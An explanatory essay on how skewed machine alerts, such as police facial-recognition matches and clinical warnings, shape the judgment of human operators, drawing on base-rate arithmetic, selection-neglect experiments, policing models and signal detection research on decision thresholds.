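# How skewed AI alerts shape the judgment of the people who respond to them

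## What alerts are and how they come to be skewed

Police officers, clinicians and content moderators spend much of their working time answering alerts. An alert, or flag, is a machine's signal that a case, person or place deserves human attention, and the operator is the person who receives it and decides how to respond. Alerts are skewed when they fall on some groups, places or categories out of proportion to how common the problem is there, which happens often. The question is whether operators who work with skewed alerts adopt the machine's pattern in their own judgment, and whether they keep it after the machine is switched off.

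The answer matters because institutions often rely on the operator to catch the machine's bias. In its *Summary* (2025) of tests on a face-search system that British police use, the Home Office conceded that in some circumstances the system wrongly suggests members of some demographic groups more often than others. The ministry added that the police were confident their training and procedures, under which two people look at every match, protect the public from that bias. This protection works only to the extent that those people judge matches independently of the system.

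### From picture to recorded result

An alert in the same system begins with an investigator's still picture of an unknown suspect, often from a security camera, phone or doorbell. Software compares the picture with about 19 million police custody photographs and scores each one for similarity. It then lists the closest photographs, leaving out any that score below a cut-off if the police have set one. A trained operator checks the list. If the operator confirms a match, the picture goes to an investigating officer, who must find other evidence before acting because police rules treat a match as intelligence, not proof. Forces run around 25,000 of these searches a month.

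Police do not always follow the rules in practice. Police inspectors reported in November 2026 that some investigators did not know a match was only intelligence, and that officers had relied too heavily on matches in a small number of cases, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage.

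People choose the cut-off, and their choice affects both how often the software finds the right person and how often it suggests a wrong one. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test with 3,513 searches for people whose photograph was in a database of about 180,000 images and 3,914 searches for people whose photograph was not. With the cut-off at 0.9, the software found 91.9% of the people who were in the database and suggested nobody for those who were not. At 0.8, it found 99.0% but suggested a wrong candidate in 2.7% of the searches for people who were not in the database. At 0.7, it found 99.8% but suggested a wrong candidate in almost a third of those searches.

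The alerts operators see depend partly on how many leads their employer wants. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reported that police chiefs raised the cut-off for a possible match after learning of the bias in September 2024. The share of searches that yielded a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, forces complained about the loss of leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision the next month.

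After the operator acts, somebody records the result. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) is a log of live facial recognition, in which cameras scan passers-by for people on a watchlist. On 6 January 2026 in Ilford High Street, the cameras scanned an estimated 18,285 faces and produced 12 alerts. All 12 were correct; seven led to an arrest, two to some other outcome and three to no action. The log doesn't count people on the watchlist who walked past without setting off an alert, and they would be hard to count. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a more general version of this problem, in which a decision-maker learns the true outcome only for the people it accepted. Similarly, an alerting system yields true outcomes only for the cases that somebody checked, and most of those are cases the system picked.

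### Base rate, false-alarm rate, precision and misses

The base rate is the share of all cases, flagged or not, that have the problem. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the machine flags. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct. A miss is a real problem that the machine does not flag or that the operator lets pass.

A system can have a low false-alarm rate even when most of its alerts are wrong, though people often assume otherwise. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that the Metropolitan Police put the false-alert rate of its live cameras at 0.0003% of more than three million faces. The British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations and got one alert, which was wrong, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), a campaign group's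 account of a newspaper story. That false-alert rate is also about 0.0003%, but precision, the share of alerts that are right, was zero at the stations and 100% in Ilford. Operators don't deal with the harmless people the system doesn't flag, so their experience of it depends on precision, which can be very low, as it is for many of the drug-safety warnings that hospital software shows to prescribers.

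In an invented example, groups A and B have 1,000 cases each and the same base rate, 5%. The machine flags 80% of the real problems in both groups, but its false-alarm rate is 4% in group A and 12% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Real problems | 50 | 50 |
| Real problems flagged | 40 | 40 |
| Real problems missed | 10 | 10 |
| Harmless cases | 950 | 950 |
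| False alarms | 38 | 114 |
| All alerts | 78 | 154 |
| Precision | 51% | 26% |

Group B draws about twice as many alerts as group A without having a single extra problem. The precision figures follow from a short formula. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of real problems that the machine flags and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

When the base rate is low, harmless cases far outnumber real ones, so *f* strongly affects the share of alerts that are wrong. In group B, a false-alarm rate of only 12% makes three in four alerts wrong.

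### Where the unevenness comes from

Sources of skew include unequal error rates (as in the table), unequal coverage, and skewed training labels. A real difference in base rates makes alerts uneven but not skewed.

The simplest cause of skew is uneven coverage. A machine can flag only what it has data on, so a city that installs gunshot sensors in some districts will get gunshot alerts only from those districts. In their log, the Metropolitan Police gave "Crime Hotspot" as the reason for their first deployments of 2026, so they put the cameras where they already expected crime. Suppose the machine in the table had group A's error rates for everyone but covered only half of group B. It would then produce 39 alerts about B and miss 30 of B's 50 problems. The alerts' precision would be 51%, the same as in A, so their quality would not reveal the gap.

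The mix of people police search for affects who is wrongly matched. When a face search goes wrong, the wrong candidate usually belongs to the same demographic group as the person in the picture, so the groups that police search for most will supply most of the wrong candidates. The National Physical Laboratory calculated that, with no cut-off and searches spread evenly over six groups, white men made up 13% of the wrong candidates at the top of the list. When it weighted the searches to match police arrest numbers, the figure rose to 47%. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people searched for can matter more than the bias of the algorithm.

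The algorithm's bias was still large. At a cut-off of 0.8, searches that should have returned no candidate returned a wrong one 0.04% of the time for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. The standard error for white subjects is as large as the estimate, which makes any exact ratio between the groups unreliable, but the difference is well beyond chance. Live cameras have produced too few errors for a similar comparison. Eight of ten false alerts in the Metropolitan Police's figures involved Black people, but the force called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant.

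A stricter cut-off reduces false alarms for everybody, but it can make those that remain more unequal between groups. In the laboratory's results, the false-alarm rate for Black subjects was about four times that for white subjects at a cut-off of 0.7 and about ten times at 0.75, and there were no false alarms at 0.9. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) finds the same pattern in census records, using a rule that raises an alert when a person matches a given number of attributes. Asian and Pacific Islander men, the group most exposed to chance matches, set off false alerts 4 times as often as Black women, the least exposed, when the rule required three matches, and 107 times as often when it required seven. The men's own rate fell from 70% to 8% over the same range. An operator working with a strict cut-off may therefore see few false alarms, with nearly all of them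 about people from one group.

Skewed training labels are harder to detect. A learning system needs examples labeled with the right answer, and Vicente and Matute (2023) point out in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* that in medicine those labels usually come from past human decisions. If doctors have regularly misdiagnosed a disease in patients with certain features, a system trained on their records will repeat the mistake. It may also pass its tests, because testers will often check it against records from the same doctors. The table depends on knowing which 50 cases in each group are real problems. With skewed labels nobody knows this, and an error rate calculated from them measures agreement with past practice.

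Alert rates can also differ because the groups really do differ. If group B has a base rate of 10% and the same error rates as group A, the system will produce 116 alerts about B, of which 80 are correct. B now gets more alerts than A because it has more problems, and the ratio of correct alerts, 80 to 40, matches the ratio of problems in the two groups. Precision in B is 69%, higher than in A, whereas in the table, where false alarms produced the extra alerts, it was lower. Comparing precision is therefore a fair first check on whether a heavily flagged group is being wrongly flagged, provided the recorded outcomes are reliable.

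A gap in false-alarm rates between two groups does not by itself prove that a machine handles one group's data worse, because error rates vary with base rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes a simulation of 20,000 people in two equal groups with base rates of 50% and 30%, where a given risk score means the same probability in both groups. At every shared cut-off, the group with the higher base rate had the higher false-alarm rate. Separate cut-offs could equalise the error rates, but precision in the group with the lower base rate then fell from 68.5% to 53.9%. Unless the base rates are equal or the machine is perfect, no setting equalises precision and both kinds of error at once. People who disagree about whether a system is biased sometimes disagree about which of these quantities should be equal.

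### What changes in the operator

Deference, carry-over, alert fatigue and deskilling are changes in an operator that are easy to confuse. Telling them apart requires observing the operator's judgments first with the machine on and then with it off, and comparing both with the judgments of similar people who never had the machine.

Deference means following the machine's signal while it is on the screen. The operator's answers shift towards the machine's, including its wrong ones, and shift back when the signal is removed. Psychologists call much the same behaviour automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. It includes overlooking problems because the system did not flag them. Carry-over is a change in the operator's own judgments that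 remains when no signal is shown, so that the operator keeps making the machine's particular mistakes, in the same direction.

One of Vicente and Matute's experiments shows both deference to skewed advice and carry-over after the advice ends. About 200 online participants sorted pictures of tissue for an invented disease, half of them with advice from a simulated AI that was always wrong about one type of sample. While the advice was on, the group receiving it misjudged 35% of these samples, against 6% for the other group. After it stopped, the figures were 18% and 5%. The gap between the groups fell from 29 percentage points to 13. The drop was due to deference, and the remaining gap was carry-over.

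Deskilling is the loss of an ability through relying on a machine, whether or not the machine was biased. The operator does worse than before when the machine is off, and the errors need not be skewed towards any group. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors were about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after some months of working with it. That overall decline does not show whether the doctors had also started to miss the same kinds of tumour as the system. Participants in the tissue experiment, by contrast, had not lost the skill of sorting, since they stayed close to perfect on every type of sample that the AI had judged correctly.

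Alert fatigue is a declining response to alerts after many of them, especially uninformative ones. While the machine is on, fatigued operators dismiss more alerts or take longer to open them. Fatigue alone gives no reason to expect them to judge cases differently once the machine is off. An operator can be both fatigued and deferential, dismissing most alerts while assuming that any unflagged case must be fine. In records from when the machine was running, deference and carry-over both appear as agreement with the machine, so those records cannot be used to separate them.

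Skewed alerts can make an operator too suspicious of a group or too dismissive of alerts about it. Group B accounts for 154 of the 232 alerts in the table, or two-thirds. An operator who goes by how often B comes up may grow suspicious of B, including its harmless members. An operator who notices that three in four alerts about B are wrong may stop taking them seriously and miss real problems. If operators dismiss half the alerts about B unread, they will lose about 20 of the 40 problems that the machine caught, on top of the 10 it missed. Yet B's base rate is the same as A's, which an operator could see by counting only the confirmed problems, 40 in each group.

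## What operators infer from cases a machine has selected

Counting confirmed problems gives the right answer in that table only because the machine catches 80% of real problems in both groups. Operators cannot check this from the alerts, because nobody looks at the other 1,768 cases, which include 20 real problems. They can only judge the two groups by extrapolating from the cases the machine picked to the cases it did not. If they treat the picked cases as a random sample, they make a mistake called selection neglect.

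A belief formed this way could cause carry-over, because operators who have concluded that the problem is more common in group B can keep acting on that conclusion without the machine.

### Three readings of the same alerts

What the 232 alerts suggest about the groups depends on which number an operator keeps track of.

| Number tracked | Group A | Group B | Impression | Feedback needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
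| Alerts | 78 | 154 | B is twice as bad | None |
| Confirmed problems | 40 | 40 | The groups are equal | Alerts that proved right |
| Precision | 51% | 26% | Alerts about B are hardly worth opening | All outcomes, including false alarms |

Operators who pass cases to somebody else and never hear the outcome can do little except count alerts.

Counting confirmed problems by group requires a record of every alert that proved right. Even then, the comparison is fair only if the groups are the same size and the machine catches the same share of problems in each. If groups A and B had equally many problems but the machine covered only half of B, operators would confirm 40 problems in A and 20 in B, and B would look half as bad.

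Tracking precision requires a record of false alarms as well as correct alerts. Precision helps operators decide how far to trust an alert about B, but it doesn't measure how common the problem is in B. Operators who confuse the two will believe that the problem affects 51% of A and 26% of B, when the true rate is 5% in both. They will therefore suspect A more, whereas operators who count alerts will suspect B. Knowing that people neglect selection is not enough to predict which group they will suspect.

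Operators could work back from precision to the base rate if they knew the machine's error rates for each group. With *P* for precision and the other letters as before, the formula for precision rearranges to

*b* / (1 − *b*) = [*P* / (1 − *P*)] × (*f* / *d*).

For group B, the odds that an alert is right are 40 to 114. Multiplying by 0.12/0.80 gives 0.053, which is the odds for a 5% base rate. For group A, 40/38 times 0.04/0.80 gives the same figure. But *d* depends on how many problems the machine missed and *f* on how many harmless cases it did not flag, and operators see neither number. They need either those rates or a sample of unflagged cases.

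### Two districts with the same problem

A wrong reading does more damage when people use it to choose where to look next, because the next results then come from the places they already suspected. Suppose that 5% of checks find an offence in each of two districts. Police make 100 checks in the first district and 200 in the second for some past reason, perhaps an alerting system no longer in use. They find 5 offences in the first and 10 in the second.

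Suppose 100 checks in one district produced 5 finds and 200 checks in a second produced 10. If the commander divides another 300 checks in proportion to the finds, the districts will again get 100 and 200 checks and yield about 5 and 10 finds. The skew will stay the same, and the finds will keep seeming to confirm the commander's view that the second district is twice as bad. Dividing finds by checks would have shown a rate of 5% in both districts and led to an even split.

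A commander who concentrates harder on the apparent trouble spot makes the skew worse. Suppose the commander divides 300 checks in proportion to the square of each district's finds. Finds of 5 and 10 have squares of 25 and 100, so the districts get 60 and 240 checks. These yield 3 and 12 finds, whose squares are 9 and 144, so the next round sends about 18 checks to the first district and 282 to the second. The ratio between the districts has gone from 2:1 to 4:1 to 16:1. After one more round, the first district gets about one check.

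The loop can start by chance, even without a biased machine. If police check two identical districts equally and make 15 finds in all, the finds will split 10 to 5, or more unevenly, about 30% of the time. A commander who then allocates checks in proportion to finds will preserve that imbalance.

### A police chief who corrects too little

The commander in this example completely ignores how many checks produced the finds. *A Behavioural Theory of Discrimination in Policing* (Hübert and Little, 2023) analyses a milder and more believable version of the mistake. The officer in the paper represents a senior official, such as a chief of police, who divides a fixed amount of police time between two groups of equal size.

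The number of crimes the police catch in a group equals the group's crime rate, *p*, times the share of time they spend on it, *w*. The model therefore suits offences that police find by looking for them, but it fits murder poorly because people report nearly all murders. The officer wants to catch crimes, but each further catch is worth less to him because he goes after the most important ones first. He may also have animus, meaning that he gets more satisfaction from catching members of one group. In the main example, an officer without animus divides his time between the groups in proportion to what he believes their crime rates are.

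His mistake concerns where those beliefs come from. He should divide the crimes caught in each group by the time spent on it, which would give him *p*. He corrects only partly, and arrives at

believed crime rate = *wp* / [(1 − *ν*)*w* + *ν*],

where *ν* (the Greek letter nu) measures his selection neglect. At *ν* = 0 the formula reduces to the true rate. At *ν* = 1 he takes the number of crimes caught for the crime rate, as the commander did. Anywhere above 0, the more he polices a group, the more criminal it looks to him.

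In equilibrium, the officer's division of time is the best one given his beliefs, and the crimes it turns up lead him to those same beliefs. Suppose the first group's true crime rate is 20% higher and the officer has no animus. With correct beliefs, he would spend 54.5% of his time on that group. With *ν* at one half, he spends 63.6% and thinks the group's crime rate is 75% higher. More generally, neglect in this example multiplies the departure from an even split by (1 + *ν*)/(1 − *ν*), until he reaches the limit on how far he can concentrate his time.

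This can happen without animus if there is some real difference in crime rates for the mistake to enlarge. Animus can also take the place of that difference. If the crime rates are equal but the officer values catching members of the first group 20% more (in the model's units), he again ends up spending 63.6% of his time on them. He also comes to believe that their crime rate is 46% higher, so he sincerely thinks that part of the imbalance his dislike produced is justified.

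With equal crime rates and no animus, however, an even split and correct beliefs are an equilibrium, and an officer with partial neglect who starts elsewhere drifts back to it. Suppose a skewed machine had sent two-thirds of police time to one group and was then removed, leaving the officer to decide for himself with *ν* at one half. By the model's equations, his ratio of time goes from 2:1 to 1.6:1, then 1.37:1, then 1.24:1. The skew outlasts the machine but fades, and it would persist indefinitely only if he made no correction at all. It would grow if he also had weaker diminishing returns, which is how the squared rule for the two districts can arise in the same model.

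Hübert and Little also consider several officers who learn from one another's results. One officer's excessive policing of a group then distorts the others' beliefs, even those of officers with no animus. They acknowledge that if each extra hour of policing catches fewer crimes than the last, an officer who overlooks this can instead underestimate crime in the group he polices most, much as operators who track precision can underrate group B. They think their result still holds, because recent research on police searches supports the assumption that catches rise in proportion to effort.

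The evidence for the officer's mistake comes from laboratory experiments on other people and from examples in policing, not from a direct test on police. In one example, a 2013 case about New York's stop-and-frisk policy, the judge criticised city officials for believing that police should stop Black and Hispanic people in proportion to their share of local crime suspects. She preferred a benchmark that took account of where police had been deployed. One test that follows from the model is to give officers accurate outside information about crime rates. If they sincerely hold false beliefs and trust the information, they should discriminate less.

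### Mixing up work and private life

Even when police time is split equally between two groups, an officer can form skewed beliefs if he meets the groups differently outside work. Hübert and Little (2025), in *Social segregation, inter-group contact, and discriminatory policing*, model officers who engage in "coarse thinking", meaning they do not fully separate their experience of crime on duty from their experience off duty. They sort their memories by group and partly forget where each encounter took place.

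Suppose an officer spends half his time at work, where 10% of his encounters with either group involve crime, and half in private life, where none do. He splits his working time equally between the two groups but spends three-quarters of his private time with the second. Overall, crime turns up in 6.7% of his encounters with the first group and 4% of those with the second. If he judges the groups by these overall rates, he will think the first is about two-thirds more criminal, though the groups behave identically in both settings.

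The officer then reinforces his own beliefs in two ways. He polices the first group more, which adds to his bad experiences of it, and he avoids its members in private, which removes the good ones. A programme that brings him into friendly contact with the group improves his beliefs, but in the model the benefit lasts only if the contact continues.

Operators who know group B mainly from alerts and group A mainly as neighbours and colleagues could fall into the same error. Switching off the machine would end the bad encounters but wouldn't give these operators any ordinary ones with group B. The 2025 model is theoretical, though, and its authors say they know of no research on how officers' choice of home or friends relates to their behaviour on the job.

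### Laboratory tests of selection neglect

Experiments in which the researcher knows the right answer can show whether people neglect selection. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) had a computer draw six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and paid participants for estimating their average. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then revealed the numbers on the side of 100 that the participant had guessed, adding some from the other side only when necessary to reach a minimum of three. Enke explained this rule in advance, and participants could start only after correctly answering questions about it.

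In one task, a participant who guessed "above" would see 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. The two hidden numbers had to be below 100, so the best guess for each was 70 and the best estimate of the overall average was 110. A comparison group of 38 people saw the same four numbers plus a 70 in place of each hidden one, and their mean estimate was 109.8. The 74 people who had to account for the hidden numbers on their own gave a mean estimate of 119.4, about halfway between the correct 110 and the 130 average of the numbers they saw.

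People differed widely around that halfway figure. In three versions of the experiment with 224 participants, about a third gave roughly correct estimates, and 51 people, or 23%, averaged the visible numbers. Many of the rest changed their approach from task to task, though their errors tended to be in the same direction. Enke later repeated the main condition with 75 new participants and found average neglect of 0.50, on a scale where 0 is the correct answer and 1 is plain averaging.

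*Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect* (López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas, 2022) has the design closest to an alerting system. Each participant had a virtual urn of 100 balls, of which 10, 40 or 60 were red, with equal probability. In each of ten rounds, the computer drew five balls, showed every red one and showed each blue one only 10% of the time. The participant then guessed the number of red balls in the urn. Even with only 10 red balls in the urn, slightly more than half of the balls shown will be red on average. A machine that flags most real problems and few harmless cases filters in a similar way.

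The experiment had three groups of 62 students each. Students who knew the exact rule chose the highest answer, 60 red balls, 31% of the time, close to the correct one-third. Students who knew only that some draws were hidden chose it 53% of the time, and those who knew nothing about hidden draws chose it 57% of the time. Among students who knew only that draws were missing, guesses got worse with experience, rising from an average of 41 in the first round to 51 in the last. These students also grew more confident, although many were seeing almost nothing but red balls from an urn that could not be more than 60% red. Courses in statistics made no difference. More reflective students did no better without the rule, since they followed the visible balls more consistently.

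People can form worse beliefs when the cases they see have been selected more accurately. In *Everyday econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2023) asked 192 people in Berlin to decide whether to invest in projects that succeeded if three ten-sided dice added up to at least 22. Participants saw one die and the results of earlier projects faced by two other players, who had seen different dice. In the last five rounds, participants invested 28% of the time when they could see the results of all those projects. The rate was 8 percentage points higher when they could see only the projects that the others had invested in, and 14 points higher when a computer that knew all three dice replaced one of the other players and invested only in successes.

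A more precise alerting system could mislead operators more about how common a problem is, because nearly every case they open will be real.

Barron and colleagues then asked 1,000 people online to make a single decision each about the dice. They compared these decisions with the same people's choices in two lotteries with stated odds, one using the correct odds and the other using the odds that the selected results seemed to show. In the main version, with 200 participants, people behaved on average about as they did in the lottery with the misleading odds. This suggests that they believed what the selected results seemed to show, and did not simply enjoy taking risks.

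The laboratory studies that Hübert and Little cite for the police officer's mistake, which include Enke's and an earlier one by Barron and colleagues, found a related but different error. Participants assumed that the average or success rate of the cases they saw held for all cases, whereas the officer in the model compares raw catches without fully allowing for effort. People who made the laboratory error with alerts would overestimate the problem in both groups of the table and think it worse in A, while those who made the officer's error would think it worse in B. The experiments make it likely that many operators will misjudge base rates, but they are much weaker evidence of which group will suffer.

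### What helps people correct for selection

Participants in Enke's experiment neglected the hidden numbers mainly because they didn't think of them. Most could have worked out what those numbers were likely to be, since almost 80% answered correctly when he asked them directly for the average of ten numbers that were all above 100, or all below it. A one-line hint to pay attention to the numbers not shown cut average neglect from 0.50 to 0.30, and median neglect from 0.50 to 0.10.

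Feedback had no measurable effect on how much people neglected selection. Enke first gave 75 people six extra tasks and told them the true averages as they went. On the next eight tasks, they neglected selection about as much as people who did the same eight without feedback. Operators who find out how each alert ended may likewise fail to learn what the alerts left out. Being busy with the visible numbers also increased neglect, which rose by 0.2 to 0.3 when Enke made those numbers harder to average or added more of them, even though the hidden numbers were just as easy to infer.

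A general warning that cases are missing seems to help little if people don't know the selection rule. Enke's hint worked on participants who already knew how the computer chose, so they could correct for the missing cases. The students of López-Pérez and colleagues who knew only that some draws were hidden did about as badly as those who knew nothing. Most operators are probably in a similar position, since they know the machine leaves cases out but don't know its error rates for each group. Giving them those rates would be like telling the students the rule, though it might not be enough where the calculation is hard. Participants in the Berlin experiment who had a full description of how projects succeeded still invested too much, though less than those without one.

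The excess investment in Berlin disappeared when all the players in a group saw the same die. Participants who saw only selected results then invested about as often as those who saw everything. Earlier investors had generally either all accepted a given number on that die or all rejected it, so the recorded results for that number were a fair sample. Operators who could see the score behind each alert would have a similar advantage, because a machine with a fixed cut-off flags either all the cases with a given score or none. They would still learn nothing about cases below the cut-off.

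## How the mix of cases moves the threshold for judging one

Many of the individual cases that operators judge are ambiguous. An operator's decision threshold is how much evidence they require before calling a case a problem. The right threshold depends on how common real problems are among the cases the operator sees, so one that suits a queue of flagged cases is usually too lax for people no AI has flagged.

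### Two overlapping curves

Signal detection theory, which psychologists adopted from radar research in the 1950s, separates two things that affect a person's errors: how well they can tell problems from harmless cases, and how readily they call something a problem.

Suppose an operator sums up everything suspicious about a case in one number. The numbers for harmless cases form a bell curve, and the numbers for real problems form a second one centered on a higher number. The curves overlap because some harmless cases look more suspicious than some real problems.

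Sensitivity, written *d′* ("d-prime"), is the number of standard deviations between the two peaks, if both curves are equally wide. At *d′* = 0 the operator can only guess. At *d′* = 2 a typical real problem looks more suspicious than about 98% of harmless cases.

The threshold is a point on the same scale, and the operator calls every case above it a problem. Lowering it, like lowering a machine's cut-off, brings more hits (real problems caught) but also more false alarms. Only better sensitivity can reduce both kinds of error at once. Researchers who know a person's hit rate and false-alarm rate can work out both quantities:

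*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

Here *z* converts a share into standard deviations, and *c* is the threshold's distance from the midpoint between the peaks, positive if the person is strict and negative if they are lax.

### The best threshold for a queue and for a population

The best threshold balances the two errors. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, set out the general calculation, which weights the value of each possible outcome by how often it occurs. It follows that an operator should call a case a problem when the evidence is more than

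[(1 − *p*) / *p*] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

times as likely to come from a real problem as from a harmless case. This number is the optimal likelihood ratio. The letter *p* stands for the share of real problems among the cases the operator is judging. In an unfiltered population that share is the base rate, and in a flagged queue it is the machine's precision.

Take an operator with *d′* = 2 who considers both errors equally bad. If half the cases in the queue are real problems, the ratio is 1 and the best threshold is the midpoint, which gives 84% hits and 16% false alarms. In an unfiltered population with 5% real problems, the ratio is 0.95/0.05, or 19. The best threshold is then about 1.5 standard deviations stricter and gives about 32% hits and 0.7% false alarms.

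The table applies both thresholds to 1,000 unfiltered cases, 50 of them real problems.

| Threshold | Problems caught | Problems missed | Harmless cases accused | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the queue | 42 | 8 | 151 | 159 |
| Best for the population | 16 | 34 | 6 | 40 |
| Accuse nobody | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

An operator who keeps using the threshold from the queue wrongly accuses about 16% of harmless people, and almost four in five of the accusations are wrong. Accusing nobody would produce far fewer errors. Yet the operator is still just as good at telling the two kinds of case apart.

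Misses and false alarms are often not equally bad. If a miss were 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the midpoint would be the right threshold for the population, and the best threshold for the queue would also be laxer by the same 1.5 standard deviations. An operator who moves from this queue to this population should become stricter by that amount, however bad a miss is relative to a false alarm.

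The example also assumes that flagged harmless cases look no more suspicious to the operator than other harmless cases. Many probably do look more suspicious, because the machine flagged them for features that the operator can also see. If their curve lay half a standard deviation further right, the midpoint in the queue would be a stricter threshold, and an operator who used it outside the queue would accuse about 11% of harmless people.

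Skewed alerts can lead an operator to use a different threshold for each group. In the first section's table, 51% of alerts about group A were right, compared with 26% for group B. Consider an operator with *d′* = 2 who considers misses and false alarms equally bad. If the operator adapted to each group's alerts separately and then kept those thresholds, they would accuse about 16% of harmless people in A, the group with fewer alerts, and 6% in B. With a single threshold suited to the whole queue, they would accuse about 9% in each group.

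### Missing rare targets and widening the category

People move their thresholds when the mix of cases changes, but often by less than they should, according to *Reconciling Signal-Detection Models of Criterion Learning with the Generalized Matching Law* (Koß, de la Cuesta-Ferrer and colleagues, 2024). Two well-known sets of experiments found shifts in opposite directions.

In the first, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search for a target among other items. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Other researchers have since found that radiologists, airport screeners and drivers looking for hazards also tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

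Even a sensible threshold produces some of these extra misses. In the worked example, the hit rate at the best threshold falls from 84% to 32% when real problems become rare. But people also give up searching sooner when targets are rare, so they miss targets they could have found.

In the second set, *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) found that people counted more things as examples of a category when real examples became rare. In the first study, 21 Harvard students looked at 1,000 dots ranging from purple to blue and said whether each was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%. By the end, these students were calling ambiguous dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students who saw a constant mix did not make this shift.

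The effect appeared even when Levari and colleagues told participants that blue dots would become rarer or asked them to keep their answers consistent. A $10 prize for the five most consistent people reduced the effect but did not remove it. When blue dots became more common instead, participants called fewer ambiguous dots blue. Similar shifts occurred when participants saw fewer threatening faces or reviewed fewer unethical research proposals.

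An operator who moves from a queue where half the cases are real problems to a population where only 5% are is in much the same position as the students who were shown fewer and fewer blue dots. If the operator reacts as the students did, the threshold for calling a case a problem will become laxer when it should become stricter.

### Why feedback changes the direction

Whether people learn if their answers were right explains much of the disagreement. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) repeated the dot task and analyzed results from 51 people, who each did it once with feedback after every dot and once without. As the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10%, participants became stricter about calling a dot blue when they got feedback and laxer when they didn't. A second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes gave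 similar results, except that people who did the task with feedback first did not become laxer when they later did it without feedback.

Lyu and colleagues think that people without feedback notice they are saying "yes" less often but can't tell whether targets have become rare or they have become too strict, so they compensate by saying "yes" more. In their view, people with feedback say "yes" less because they see that more of their mistakes are false alarms.

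Another explanation is that people compare each item with those they have seen recently, so an ambiguous dot looks bluer after a run of purple ones. Albrecht and Spektor's *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* cites in support a 2022 study by Levari, in which adding more extreme examples of the rare category reduced or removed the effect. Operators who still see an occasional blatant case might therefore keep a steadier idea of what counts as a problem.

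Later studies mostly support the role of feedback. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) asked people to find a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 80% or 20% of displays. The 106 participants who received feedback missed Ts more often when they were rare. The 98 who received none missed Ts about as often whether they were rare or common, but gave more false alarms when they were rare. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* reports two further experiments in which changing the frequency of blue items shifted what people called blue.

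The shift towards strictness is the more dependable of the two. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) reviews studies in which it appeared even without feedback, because participants knew how rare the targets were. The opposite shift is most reliable when people get no feedback, don't know the base rate and are judging a category with no clear definition. When people compared photographs of faces without feedback, they became laxer in one study, slightly laxer in another and no different in a third. This evidence suggests that operators are more at risk of widening the category when they judge whether somebody is behaving suspiciously than when they judge whether two photographs show the same person.

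### Thresholds that outlast the mix

The most useful experiments on carry-over move people from one mix of cases to another. *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022) used judgments from 803 people on an app for labelling medical images. They sorted pictures of skin lesions into melanomas and harmless moles, in blocks of 80. Melanomas made up either 50% or 20% of a block, and in some blocks they got feedback on every answer.

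After a block with feedback, people were laxer in the next block than was usual for that kind of block if 50% of the earlier cases had been melanomas, and stricter if 20% had been. Blocks without feedback had no clear effect on the next one. The shifts were small to moderate, at 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations, but they were as large in the second half of the next block as in the first. They did not depend significantly on the delay between blocks, which could be a day or more. Medical expertise made no difference to the shifts.

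A flagged queue in which operators learn how their cases turned out resembles the block with 50% melanomas and feedback. Wolfe's results suggest that such a queue would leave operators somewhat too lax when they later judged unfiltered cases. But no machine picked the lesions, and a block of 80 pictures is short compared with months of answering alerts.

An older attempt to help people find rare targets supports the same conclusion. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies and only one improved detection. In that one, they inserted bursts of trials with many targets and feedback among the ordinary trials, which had few targets and no feedback. People then found more of the rare targets but also gave more false alarms, as they would with a laxer threshold.

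Feedback probably also affects whether people correct a carried-over threshold. In the blood-cell experiment by Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 12 novices first judged cells with feedback, ending with a stretch in which only 20% were abnormal. They then judged 120 cells without feedback, half of them abnormal. They stayed strict throughout these 120 cells, and their average *c* did not change significantly (0.83 over the first 60 and 0.91 over the last 60). Rare targets and feedback shifted experts' judgments in the same direction as novices', but less strongly.

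Real operators usually learn the outcome of a case only if somebody checks it. If they check everyone they suspect, they will discover their false alarms, which should push an overly lax threshold back up. Lyu and colleagues point out that delayed and incomplete feedback still need testing.

### When the machine also recommends an answer

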